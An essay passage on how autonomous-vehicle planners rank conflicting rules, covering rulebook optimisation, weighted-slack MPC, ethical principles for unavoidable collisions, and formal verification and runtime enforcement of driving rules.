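A planner can use a ranking to compare trajectories, but it also needs a way to find a good one quickly. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) require that, for any two rules, either one ranks above the other or they rank equally. Their program first looks for a way to satisfy every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the rules group by group, starting with the least important, and keeps the breaches as small as it can. When a pedestrian walks into the lane, for example, the car may drop below the minimum speed or change lanes before the program relaxes the rule against collisions.

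The same program can evaluate a completed trajectory, which fails if the program can find another that breaks the rules less. This method requires information about how everyone else will move, so a longer version of the work, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), adds a planner that uses only what the car's sensors detect.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) combines strict priority with the thresholds and a limit on computing time. The algorithm takes the rules in order and divides the possible ways of driving into regions. Because it assumes that a small change in driving can change the risk only by a limited amount, it can calculate the lowest risk that each region could contain. It discards regions that cannot contain the best option and divides the others further. All options that meet a rule's threshold go on to the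 next rule. If none do, the algorithm looks for the smallest excess over the threshold.

The algorithm can stop at any time and report how far its answer could be from the best one at each level. Wongpiromsarn proves that this limit is valid however long the algorithm runs, if the assumption about small changes holds.

In a simulated test, a car merged into a motorway lane between two other vehicles. The rules, from most to least important, were to avoid collisions, avoid forcing the vehicle behind to brake hard, keep a three-second gap and drive comfortably. The simulation covered 200 combinations of how the other drivers might behave, including drivers who did not react to the car at all. The starting trajectory had an excess risk of 0.28 on the braking rule and 0.6 on the comfort rule, and none on the other two. After about 50 milliseconds, the algorithm had reduced the excess risk to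 0 for braking and 0.40 for comfort, so only the comfort rule was still over its threshold.

The algorithm needed about 370 risk calculations, and the 50 milliseconds do not include the time they took. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to replace the simulation in practice, but the limit on the error does not yet account for a network's mistakes. The limit on how fast risk can change was also estimated from samples, so the guarantee is weaker in this test than in the proof. The thresholds were generous too, since the car counted as meeting the three-second rule if the gap fell short by no more than two seconds on average in the worst tenth of cases.

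### Priority as a bias

A faster approach keeps a single cost function and ranks the rules by the size of their weights. An ordinary weighted sum generally allows trade-offs between priority levels, so *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) shrinks the weights of lower rules at different rates during the calculation to bring the sum closer to the strict order. The paper proves convergence only for the most important rule, and it is still unknown when the method finds the best solution for the whole ranking.

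Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, accept the trade-offs in return for faster computation. Their planner, built at the Daimler Truck subsidiary Torc Robotics, sorts constraints into four tiers: safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a slack variable, which lets the planner breach that tier's constraints at a penalty. The penalty is the square of the breach multiplied by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and top speed cannot be breached.

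Squaring the size of each breach makes the penalty for small breaches very low. Going one centimetre past the planner's road-edge limit adds a penalty of 10,000, while exceeding the speed limit by one metre per second adds 100,000. The planner will therefore break the safety constraint slightly to avoid a larger breach of a regulation. Hajieghrary and colleagues call this a priority bias and say that it does not guarantee the strict order. The planner records how far it relaxed each constraint at every step, so an investigator can check afterwards which ones gave way.

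They tested the planner in simulation on 150 complex traffic scenes from Waymo's recorded data. It made a new plan every 100 milliseconds, and the median calculation took 28 milliseconds on a workstation. Without a time limit, the slowest calculation took 5.74 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds on the solver, the slowest took 104 milliseconds. In the 11.9 per cent of cases that reached the limit, the car used the best answer found by then.

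On 16 rules about safety and traffic regulation, the planner's average compliance was 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a replay of the human drivers. Two simpler planners scored 91.8 and 91.5 per cent. To test whether the tiers explained the result, Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight, and the shortfall from the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When they raised every weight to the level used for safety, the shortfall was 1.03 points, so the planner's performance depended on differences between the weights and not just on heavy penalties.

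Although the average was close, safety compliance fell by 2.9 points on the rule against entering surfaces that vehicles cannot cross and by 2.1 points on the rule about staying on the drivable road, mostly in scenes where the car's path differed most from the human driver's. Gains on other rules, including 2.6 points on following distance, offset these losses because the average counts all 16 rules equally. The researchers' own catalogue, however, ranks the rule about surfaces far above following distance. Under a strict ranking, better following distances could not make up for leaving the road.

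## Which prohibition should give way in an unavoidable collision

A planner can apply a ranking of rules, but somebody has to decide which rule about people ranks highest. This decision is harder in the invented collision if the designer adds two rules that almost everyone would accept, one against colliding with a person on foot and one against colliding with another vehicle. Suppose these rules cover any manoeuvre with a substantial chance of such a collision. The rule about people on foot then forbids braking in lane (A), swerving onto the pavement (C) and not braking (D), and the rule about vehicles forbids swerving into the oncoming car (B). Every option breaks one of the two rules, which makes this a conflict of prohibitions.

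Four principles for choosing among the manoeuvres have serious defenders.

| Principle | Selects | Who bears the risk | What the software must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | C | The bystander | How likely and how severe each collision is |
| Protect the most vulnerable | B | The oncoming driver and the passenger | Who is on foot and who is in a vehicle |
| Avoid collisions that are the car's fault | A | The pedestrian | Who broke a rule |
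| Do not redirect harm | A | The pedestrian | Whom the car endangered before it turned |

Carrying on without braking (D) endangers the same person as braking does, so the last two principles need a further rule to exclude it. Any rule that favours a softer impact is enough.

### Least total harm

The case for C is that everyone's safety matters equally, so a smaller expected harm is better regardless of who suffers it. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, objects with another example. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the motorcycle and save the pedestrians. A car that minimises total harm has to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake,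 so something other than the amount of harm must matter, probably the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

This is a good objection to the general principle, but it is weaker in the invented collision. Keeling's car hits nobody if it brakes, whereas the car in the invented collision will probably hit the pedestrian. Philippa Foot, who devised the trolley case in 1967, thought this difference was decisive. As Keeling explains, Foot's trolley driver must kill either one person or five, and the duty not to kill five is stronger. The surgeon in Transplant must choose between killing one and letting five die, and should not kill. A designer could therefore reject least total harm in the motorcyclist case and keep it for cases where the car will hit someone whichever way it goes.

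The limited version still relies on the planner's estimates, which are too rough to separate C from B.

### Protecting the most vulnerable

Gerdes and Thornton's three collision rules put pedestrians first because they have no vehicle to protect them and did not bring a heavy machine onto the road. Under these rules, the choice is therefore B.

Part of B is easy to defend. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other people from an equal or greater one. B exposes the passenger to a risk of 0.10 to protect the pedestrian from one of 0.45. The passenger also chose to ride in the car that is causing the danger.

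The oncoming driver made no such choice. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes asks why it would be acceptable to avoid a bicycle by swerving into a car whose driver was obeying the law. Someone who defends B has to answer that driving makes a person liable to bear risks for people on foot. Many people would accept that for small risks, but probably not for a head-on crash at speed.

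### Avoiding fault

Ranking collisions by fault keeps the car in its lane here, as it did in the rulebook experiment. The pedestrian stepped into the road, while the bystander and the oncoming driver did nothing wrong. It seems fair that the person who created a danger should bear it if somebody must.

Courts decide fault afterwards, with evidence and time that the car does not have. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Florida, where the law presumes that a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead was negligent. The driver can rebut the presumption by showing that their own vehicle had a mechanical failure, or that the vehicle ahead stopped unexpectedly or illegally, or suddenly changed lanes. A car's planning software would have to settle such questions in a fraction of a second.

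Fault is also a poor measure of what someone deserves. A five-year-old who runs after a ball may cause a collision without being to blame for it, and even a careless adult does not deserve serious injury. Manufacturers have a financial interest in this principle because it minimises their liability, whether or not it minimises harm.

### Gerdes's argument from the duty of care

Gerdes has moved away from the rules that select B. D'Amato and colleagues, who include Gerdes and several collaborators at Ford, argue that driving rests on a social contract whose terms are in the traffic code, court decisions and jury instructions. Under it, each driver owes every other road user a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to injure them. They write that nothing in American traffic codes or appeal decisions obliges a driver to minimise the harm a crash does to society as a whole.

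The main principle of one proposal is that a car may not breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. The car may break a traffic rule to prevent an imminent collision, but only if no lawful action would prevent it, obeying the rule is expected to cause greater harm, and breaking the rule breaches no duty to anyone else.

This permission comes from the legal defence of necessity. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In Florida, a defendant who claims necessity must have faced a real and imminent danger, had no reasonable alternative, and avoided more harm than they caused.

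D'Amato and colleagues turn the principle into distances around the car. The collision envelope is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. The duty-of-care envelope is larger. It marks the smallest distance that respects what other people can reasonably expect, and it varies with speed, the road surface and the type of road user. When the planner predicts a collision, it tries the following in order:

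1. Avoid the collision, keep everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope and obey the traffic code.
2. If that fails, let only the person or object causing the emergency inside that envelope.
3. If that fails too, break the traffic code, provided that the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state afterwards and brings nobody new inside the envelope.
4. As a last resort, brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the collision, still without bringing in anybody new.

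They apply this to a pedestrian who suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another car is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can. The invented collision adds a bystander on the pavement. The same rule protects the bystander, so the car takes option A. Option D fails the last step because the car does not brake under that option.

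Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the car tries to resolve the conflict with the person who caused it, without involving anyone else. The planner does not need to estimate injuries, and people who follow the rules of the road know that the car will not choose to hit them as the less harmful option.

But the law is less strict than this principle. Florida's test compares the harm avoided with the harm caused, which could excuse a swerve that bruises one person to save another's life. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge adopting a strict interpretation, which reduces this comparison to whether the car causes another collision. The social contract is compatible with their principle but doesn't require it.

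Their philosophical support is also weaker than it looks. They cite Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 paper on the trolley problem for the view that rights take precedence over utility. But in that paper Thomson allowed a bystander to turn the trolley towards one person to save five, and did not give up that view until 2008. Lawlor (2022) asks in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* what justifies a rule that cars should not swerve if people should divert the trolley. Someone could answer that the invented collision trades one person for one or two others, or that swerving is unpredictable. Neither answer helps if five people are in the road and the car can reliably predict what a swerve would do.

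The principle is hardest to defend when it forbids a near miss. Even in the last two steps, the car is not allowed to bring anybody new inside the duty-of-care envelope, which is much larger than the collision envelope. The car could therefore hit a pedestrian because avoiding them would take it too close to a cyclist, even if it would almost certainly miss the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious envelope can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, and they propose making it smaller, but there will still be cases in which a slight intrusion would save a life.

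The fairness argument also fails when the car created the emergency. If the car's error puts it on course to hit a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully, the principle leaves the whole risk with someone who has done nothing wrong. Avoiding fault, by contrast, does not decide the case, because every available collision would be the car's fault. The designer would need another rule to choose between them.

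### Claims of different strength

A designer can rank people's claims to protection instead of ranking the rules themselves. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out the Ethical Valence Theory in detail. Under this theory, a person's claim to safety gives the car a reason to protect them, but other reasons can outweigh it. The claim is stronger if the person would be hurt more badly. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much the public wants cars to protect people of that type.

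A moral profile determines how the car combines claims and valences. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

The car uses these profiles only in a dilemma, when every action would break at least one of three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic rules. It then estimates the harm to each person from the change in speed that the crash would cause and the person's vulnerability. A frontal car crash counts as severe above a change of 7.78 metres per second, and a collision with a pedestrian above 6.94. The car averages the estimated harm over each action's possible outcomes. In the example, most actions succeed with a probability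 of 0.8 and otherwise turn into one of the two neighbouring actions.

In the worked example, a car carrying a child and two adults can hit another car, a child on foot or a wall. The child on foot has the highest valence.

| Speed of the car | Speed change: other car | Speed change: child on foot | Speed change: wall | Altruism | Egoism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 23.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
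| 7.5 m/s | 14.87 | 5.63 | 6.07 | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At the lower speed, neither collision would be severe for the people it endangers, so the altruistic car hits the wall to protect the child and the egoistic car hits the child to protect its passengers. At the higher speed, both collisions would be severe, and the choices reverse. The altruistic car hits the child because hitting the wall would seriously endanger its passengers, and the egoistic car hits the wall because hitting the child would seriously endanger the child. Someone who chose the altruistic setting to protect children would have a car that hits a child in the crashes most likely to kill one.

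The reversal happens because each profile's choice changes at a fixed limit, regardless of how far each of the two risks exceeds it. In the invented collision, both profiles favour B if pedestrians have a higher valence than people in cars and the limit for severe harm is between 0.2 and 0.5. B is then the only manoeuvre that puts nobody at severe risk.

Evans and colleagues concede that their theory discriminates between road users, and they ask what should happen if public opinion threatens civil rights. Their sample ranking uses age, which the German rules forbid, and places a child in a car above an adult on foot. A designer could drop age and rank people only by how they travel, which would bring the theory much closer to protecting the most vulnerable.

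They also say the theory does not add up different people's claims. But when the car compares groups, it gives priority to the group with more high-ranking members, so the number of these members still affects its choice.

### Leaving the choice to chance

The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum has proposed that a machine in a moral dilemma should choose at random. If a car picks its victim by a rule, people will treat it as a moral agent that has judged one person's life to be worth less than another's, a judgment that a random choice does not express. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek similarly argued that a human rescuer who can save either one stranger or five might toss a coin to give each of them an equal chance.

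A lottery over all four manoeuvres would be absurd, because the car would not brake a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that the designer removes B and D, which strict consequentialism and the two deontological rules all forbid, and has the car choose between A and C with equal probability. The pedestrian then faces a risk of 0.225 and the bystander a risk of 0.09, for a total of 0.315. The total is 0.18 if the car always swerves onto the pavement.

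The consequentialist will object to the extra harm, and the deontologist will object that the car endangers the bystander half of the time. The lottery also leaves the designer responsible, since someone has to decide which manoeuvres to include and how likely each should be. It also makes the car harder for other road users to predict. A lottery is more attractive when the claims are equal, for example when the car must hit one of two people and the risks are the same. Choosing at random then adds no expected harm and avoids a systematic bias, such as one against whoever is on the right.

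### Deaths above the unavoidable minimum

The definition of a dilemma in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) helps to explain the appeal of chance. If an agent must choose between an action that kills Alice and one that kills Bob, the agent faces a dilemma because either choice determines who dies. If a third action kills one of them unpredictably, one person still dies, but the agent can avoid deciding which one, so there is no longer a dilemma in this sense.

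They treat blame as a separate question. By their definition, an agent is to blame for an outcome only if the agent could have prevented it. With or without the third action, the agent is to blame for the death of whichever person dies, but not for the fact that somebody died, because nothing could have prevented that.

Naumov and Yew limit what an agent may do by capping the cost of its actions. For a rule about saving lives, an action's cost is the number of people it is guaranteed to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. If four actions are guaranteed to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the minimum is 5 and the costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2. A car with a limit of 0 must take one of the two actions that kill five people. A limit of 2 would also allow the action that kills seven.

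In Naumov and Yew's model, a forbidden action has an infinite cost and at least one action always has a cost of zero, so the car always has a permitted option. The model therefore cannot represent a true conflict of absolute prohibitions, because if all four manoeuvres were forbidden, none could have a cost of zero.

Counting guaranteed deaths doesn't help in the invented collision either, because no manoeuvre is certain to kill anyone, so all four would score zero. Using total risk instead gives scores of 0.27 for A, 0.02 for B, 0 for C and 0.72 for D. These scores show how much of each manoeuvre's risk the car could have avoided, but choosing the lowest is the same as minimising total harm.

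### When two cars act together

Naumov and Yew also consider two self-driving cars, a and b, approaching four pedestrians stranded on a busy four-lane road. Neither car can stop in time. Each can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus. The table lists who dies. Only some of the passengers in each bus die.

| | Car b pulls left | Car b goes straight | Car b pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
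| Car a pulls left | The pedestrians | People in both cars | People in car b and its bus |
| Car a goes straight | People in both cars | The pedestrians | People in car b and its bus |
| Car a pulls right | People in car a and its bus | People in car a and its bus | People in both cars and both buses |

If car a decides alone, it can guarantee that the pedestrians live only by hitting a bus. If it pulls left or goes straight, the result depends on what car b does. If the two cars decide together, they can also save the pedestrians by colliding with each other, which spares both buses.

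The same policy can have different effects when a car acts alone and when two cars decide jointly. Naumov and Yew's example is the Mercedes policy of putting a car's occupants first, which the company later retracted. They interpret it as forbidding any action that is guaranteed to kill more people inside the car than necessary. A Mercedes acting alone could not pull right into the bus, but it could pull left, because a collision with the other car is possible but not certain. If the policy applies to a joint decision by two Mercedes cars, they can't choose to collide, because this would certainly kill their passengers, and the pedestrians then die whatever the cars do.

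Coordination between cars turns risks into certainties, so a rule against causing guaranteed deaths forbids more actions as cars share more information. Naumov and Yew think the policy should apply to each car separately. Otherwise, a fleet might sacrifice one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect the people in the car.

Cooperation between cars could also make a dilemma easier. Suppose the oncoming car in the invented collision is also self-driving, receives a warning and moves aside, reducing the chance of a crash from 0.5 to 0.1. The total risk of B would fall to 0.04, and a car that minimises harm would choose B instead of C. If the oncoming car moved far enough to stay outside the duty-of-care envelope, Gerdes's principle would also permit B.

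### Whether a wrong remains

Suppose braking in lane is the right choice and the car hits the pedestrian. Philosophers disagree about whether the prohibition on hitting people was still binding in that case.

W. D. Ross argues in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that such a prohibition is a prima facie duty, so someone who breaks it to fulfil a weightier duty does nothing wrong. The overridden duty still has some force, so a person who breaks a promise to help somebody in distress should feel some compunction and make it up to the person they let down.

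Ross gave no formula for weighing duties and relied on judgment in each case. Doat (2024), in *Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?*, likewise argues that moral judgment depends on the situation and cannot be formalised. If so, a designer who follows Ross knows that the collision has a right answer but has no general method for finding it.

Bernard Williams objected in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that this picture makes moral conflict look like a mistake. If someone ought to do each of two things, it seems to follow that they ought to do both. But if they cannot do both, it is false that they ought to, which is a contradiction. Most philosophers avoid it by denying one of the two duties. Williams instead denied that the two duties imply a duty to do both. On this view, the car's designer can accept that the car ought to spare the pedestrian and ought to spare the bystander, without concluding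 that it ought to spare both. The unmet duty still applies, and a decent person will regret not meeting it.

Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that such conflicts do not show that a moral code is inconsistent. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but the cards might be dealt so that this never happens. For Marcus, a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible situation. The two prohibitions on collisions pass this test, since a car obeys both on nearly every journey.

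Marcus concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that their duties conflict less often. This may be the most useful advice for a car designer in the philosophy of dilemmas, because it shifts attention from the final second to earlier decisions, such as how fast the car approached the pedestrian.

Regret is weak evidence of wrongdoing, however. Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any onlooker, and we would think less of him if he did not, but he has done nothing wrong. A car feels nothing, so the practical question is what somebody owes the victim. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into a cabin and burning the furniture. The hiker acted rightly but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, a manufacturer might owe the bystander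 compensation even if driving onto the pavement was the right choice.

Threshold deontologists who let the car redirect harm when that halves the total risk may say either that the bystander's protection lapsed at the threshold or that it remained in force and the car was justified in overriding it. The second account fits better with the idea of compensating the bystander. An absolutist has no threshold to appeal to and must either accept that the car does wrong whatever it does or narrow one of the prohibitions.

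In effect, Gerdes narrows the prohibitions. The duty of care requires only reasonable care to avoid hitting people, which is less than a duty never to hit them. A car that brakes as hard as it can has met that duty to everyone, including the pedestrian, so no genuine prohibition has given way. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, similarly argues that Foot's trolley case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never intended it as one. Foot thought the driver should steer towards the one person, and a choice with a right answer may be terrible without being a dilemma.

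### Whether such collisions happen

In August 2026, David Twohig, an automotive expert who has worked for Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, Twohig's view is that a self-driving car should, in theory, always be able to prevent an accident.

Some collisions are unavoidable. In Goodall's example, a stationary car cannot prevent a truck from hitting it from behind, and *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) predicts that other road users will keep making some collisions unavoidable. But an unavoidable collision is only a dilemma if the car can still choose whom to hit. Keeling reports Himmelreich's argument that this rarely happens, because a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice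 can usually stop, and one going too fast to stop may not have enough control to choose.

*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that the trolley case misrepresents how the software works. A car makes a long series of decisions with incomplete information, so it never faces a single choice with known results. Someone would also have to specify the right answer to a dilemma before a system that learns from rewards could learn it, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* accepts that dilemmas are relevant but calls them overhyped. Its writer belonged to an influential working group that briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation.

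Keeling replies that a simplified case can be informative even if it never happens. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still describes how pressure and temperature affect real ones. Trolley cases isolate what matters morally, such as the difference between killing and letting die. This is still necessary under uncertainty, because a car cannot weigh possible outcomes by their probability until someone has decided how bad each one is. Roff's conclusion is closer to this view than the paper's title suggests, since Roff wants people to examine the objectives and values that engineers give these systems.

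Designers set priorities even if they never think about dilemmas. As Gerdes points out, if a car has no explicit rule for an unavoidable collision, its other rules will determine what it does. D'Amato and colleagues expect such collisions to be extremely rare but still want developers to settle the priorities in advance.

Published incidents support both sides to some extent. The Tesla in Romania that swerved into an oncoming car while avoiding a person on the road closely resembled B, although it was not a robotaxi. The best-known robotaxi case, mentioned in Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), is different. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her down the street as it tried to pull over. Clearing the lane after a crash is normally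 a good rule, but it should obviously give way when someone may be under the car. A better ranking of the rules would not have been enough, because the car failed to recognise that she was there.

More recent collisions also look like ordinary driving failures. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) lists a Waymo that struck a child in January 2026. O'Malley's (2026) essay on self-driving cars in Britain describes one that hit an oncoming motorbike in London on 27 June while trying to turn right. Neither source describes a choice between victims. Crash reports might not reveal such choices, though, because a car that brakes leaves the same wreckage whether or not its software also evaluated swerving.

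Milder conflicts between rules are much more common. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) gives examples such as an ambulance that needs a robotaxi to clear a junction, or a police officer who waves traffic through against the signal. In July 2026, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Tsipursky cites an insurance industry study that found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers, but crash statistics do not capture this interference, because a robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

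The principles for unavoidable collisions give little help when an ambulance needs to pass a car waiting at a red light. Nobody is about to be hit, so minimizing total harm would require estimating how a minute's delay would affect an unknown patient. Gerdes's principle lets a car break an explicit traffic rule only to prevent an imminent collision, so the car could not move forward unless traffic law made an exception. Tsipursky wants manufacturers to identify such conflicts in advance and demonstrate what their cars do in each, including when a person with authority may override the software.

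## Testing whether a car follows the rules

A manufacturer that wants to show how its cars handle conflicting rules has to establish that the software obeys the rules as written, which engineers call verification, and that those rules are the right ones, which they call validation. In the invented collision, a car that always brakes in its lane perfectly obeys the rule against redirecting harm, but a utilitarian could accept the verification and still think the car has the wrong rule.

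Dyoub and Lisi (2025) report in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that most machine ethics projects offer no evaluation or only an informal one, and that very few support their claims with a formal proof.

Dyoub and Lisi first look for faults in the rules. A set of rules is incomplete if, for example, one rule applies when children are nearby but no part of the software ever reports that they are. It is inconsistent if the same facts lead to opposite conclusions, circular if the rules depend on one another in a loop, and redundant if one rule repeats another. Their example is medical, but a program could check a car's rules for the same four faults before the car is driven.

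### Model checking

A test drive covers only the situations that arise during it, and a simulation covers only those its designers included. A model checker is a program that searches every state a model of the system can reach. It either confirms that a stated property holds in all of them or reports a sequence of steps that violates it.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this method to ethical decisions. Their decision-maker is a rational agent, a program that explicitly records its beliefs, its goals and the actions it has committed to. Normally, the agent follows plans that its designers have already checked. In an emergency, a separate planner proposes new plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would break.

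The agent then compares the plans under an ethical policy, which ranks the principles by how serious they are in that context. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that this ranking is a total order, so unlike a rulebook, it cannot leave the priority between two principles undefined.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) uses an unmanned aircraft as its example, not a car. The main property the researchers verified was that the agent would choose a plan that broke a principle only if all the other available plans were worse.

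The invented collision can show what such a proof adds to ordinary testing. Suppose the policy ranks the principles in this order: do not endanger pedestrians, do not endanger people in a vehicle, brake, and stay in the lane.

| Manoeuvre | Principles it breaks, most serious first |
|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | Endangers a person on foot |
| B. Swerve into the oncoming car | Endangers people in a vehicle; leaves the lane |
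| C. Swerve onto the pavement | Endangers a person on foot; leaves the lane |
| D. Do not brake | Endangers a person on foot; fails to brake |

Under this policy the car should choose B if it can, then A, then C, and D only if nothing else is possible. The planner might offer any combination of these four plans, which makes 15 cases with at least one option. Suppose a programming mistake makes the agent compare only the most serious principle each plan breaks and settle ties by taking the first plan on the list. If D is first on the list, the car carries on without braking in the three cases where D is available with A, C or both, but B is not. A tester who always includes B will miss the mistake, but a model checker tries all 15 cases and reports the three failures.

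Dennis and colleagues used a checker called AJPF, which examines the actual program that the agent will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that checking in advance does not slow the agent down in operation. Engineers write the properties it checks in a temporal logic with terms for "always", "eventually" and "the agent believes". *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applies the same checker to an agent that drives a road vehicle.

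The search grows quickly because each yes-or-no belief doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 beliefs give about a million and 30 about a billion. Researchers therefore check the decision-making part alone and replace the cameras, brakes and steering with simple statements such as "there is a pedestrian ahead". In a talk on this work, Fisher said that the method verifies what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

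### Run-time enforcement

A proof made before the journey covers only the program the researchers checked, in the situations their model included. In run-time enforcement, a second program monitors the system during the journey and overrides it when it is about to break a rule.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. They designed it for a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, but the form of the rules would suit a car. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. A car's rule might be to brake hard if a person is in the lane, unless the next lane is empty, in which case the car should change lanes.

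The enforcer turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules and runs a formal model of those rules. If a condition holds, the model produces an obligation, which the robot carries out instead of its planned action. The enforcer therefore both blocks forbidden actions and supplies their replacements.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the enforcer selected the correct obligation in all of them. It took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about a metre in 76 milliseconds.

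In tests with up to 1,200 clauses, doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the time needed to run the model. For a set the size of Autocar, a published collection of 39 rules, the model took about 15 milliseconds. The rest of the system would bring the total to roughly 90 milliseconds, nearly as long as the 100 milliseconds between plans in Torc's truck planner.

The enforcer can safely change a robot's behaviour only when the robot is in a stable state, and for a car this may be a bigger obstacle than speed. A car halfway through a swerve is not stable, unlike a robot standing beside a patient, which usually is.

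The perfect score also shows only that the robot obeyed its rules, because the researchers derived the expected answers from those same rules. One of the rules applies when a patient stops exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement, and if it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient how to proceed. If the patient also has physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

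The model goes through these exceptions in order and stops at the first condition that is false. So a patient who completes every repetition and then feels pain gets the next exercise, and the enforcer passes the test if it shows that exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. Someone reading the English rule might not expect this result, but the 750 tests could not have revealed it as a mistake.

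To check the rules themselves, they interviewed four academics who work on such rules. The academics' comments led to several changes, including a new rule about patients who complain of being tired. One academic thought the rule against the robot sharing a patient's data without consent reflected a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. As with many shared prohibitions for cars, they could keep the rule without agreeing on the reason for it.

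### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulations such as Geisslinger and colleagues' 2,000 scenarios measure how much risk a planner creates. The benchmark *ScenicRules*, released in February 2026, identifies which of its ranked rules a planner breaks and searches for situations where the planner breaks them.

The benchmark has 19 rules in seven groups. In the researchers' default order, safety-critical rules come first, followed by rules on keeping to the road structure. Rules that make traffic safer and smoother come next, then rules that make the car predictable to others, then precautions against future risks. Progress towards the destination and passenger comfort come last. Grouping makes the ranking manageable, since there are more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways to order 19 separate rules.

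Of its 227 scenarios, 200 represent common traffic situations. Half of these involve two other vehicles, and half add a pedestrian. The researchers chose them from several thousand combinations of positions and manoeuvres, so that each omitted combination differs from a chosen one in at most two features. The other 27 are near-accidents reconstructed from California's reports of collisions involving automated vehicles. A language model turned each report into a simulation program, and people made small corrections.

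Each scenario leaves some details open, such as the speeds of the vehicles. A search program runs the scenario 30 times with different values, using earlier results to choose the next ones. The researchers tested two simple planners, one that followed a given path under hand-written rules and one that had learned to drive by trial and error. The severity score in the table runs from 0, when a planner breaks no rule, to 1, when it breaks them all.

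| Scenarios | Runs with a breach, rule-based | Runs with a breach, learned | Average severity, rule-based | Average severity, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with a pedestrian or cyclist | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

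The learned planner did worse in common situations but better in near-accidents, possibly because a planner tied to a given path has few ways to avoid a crash.

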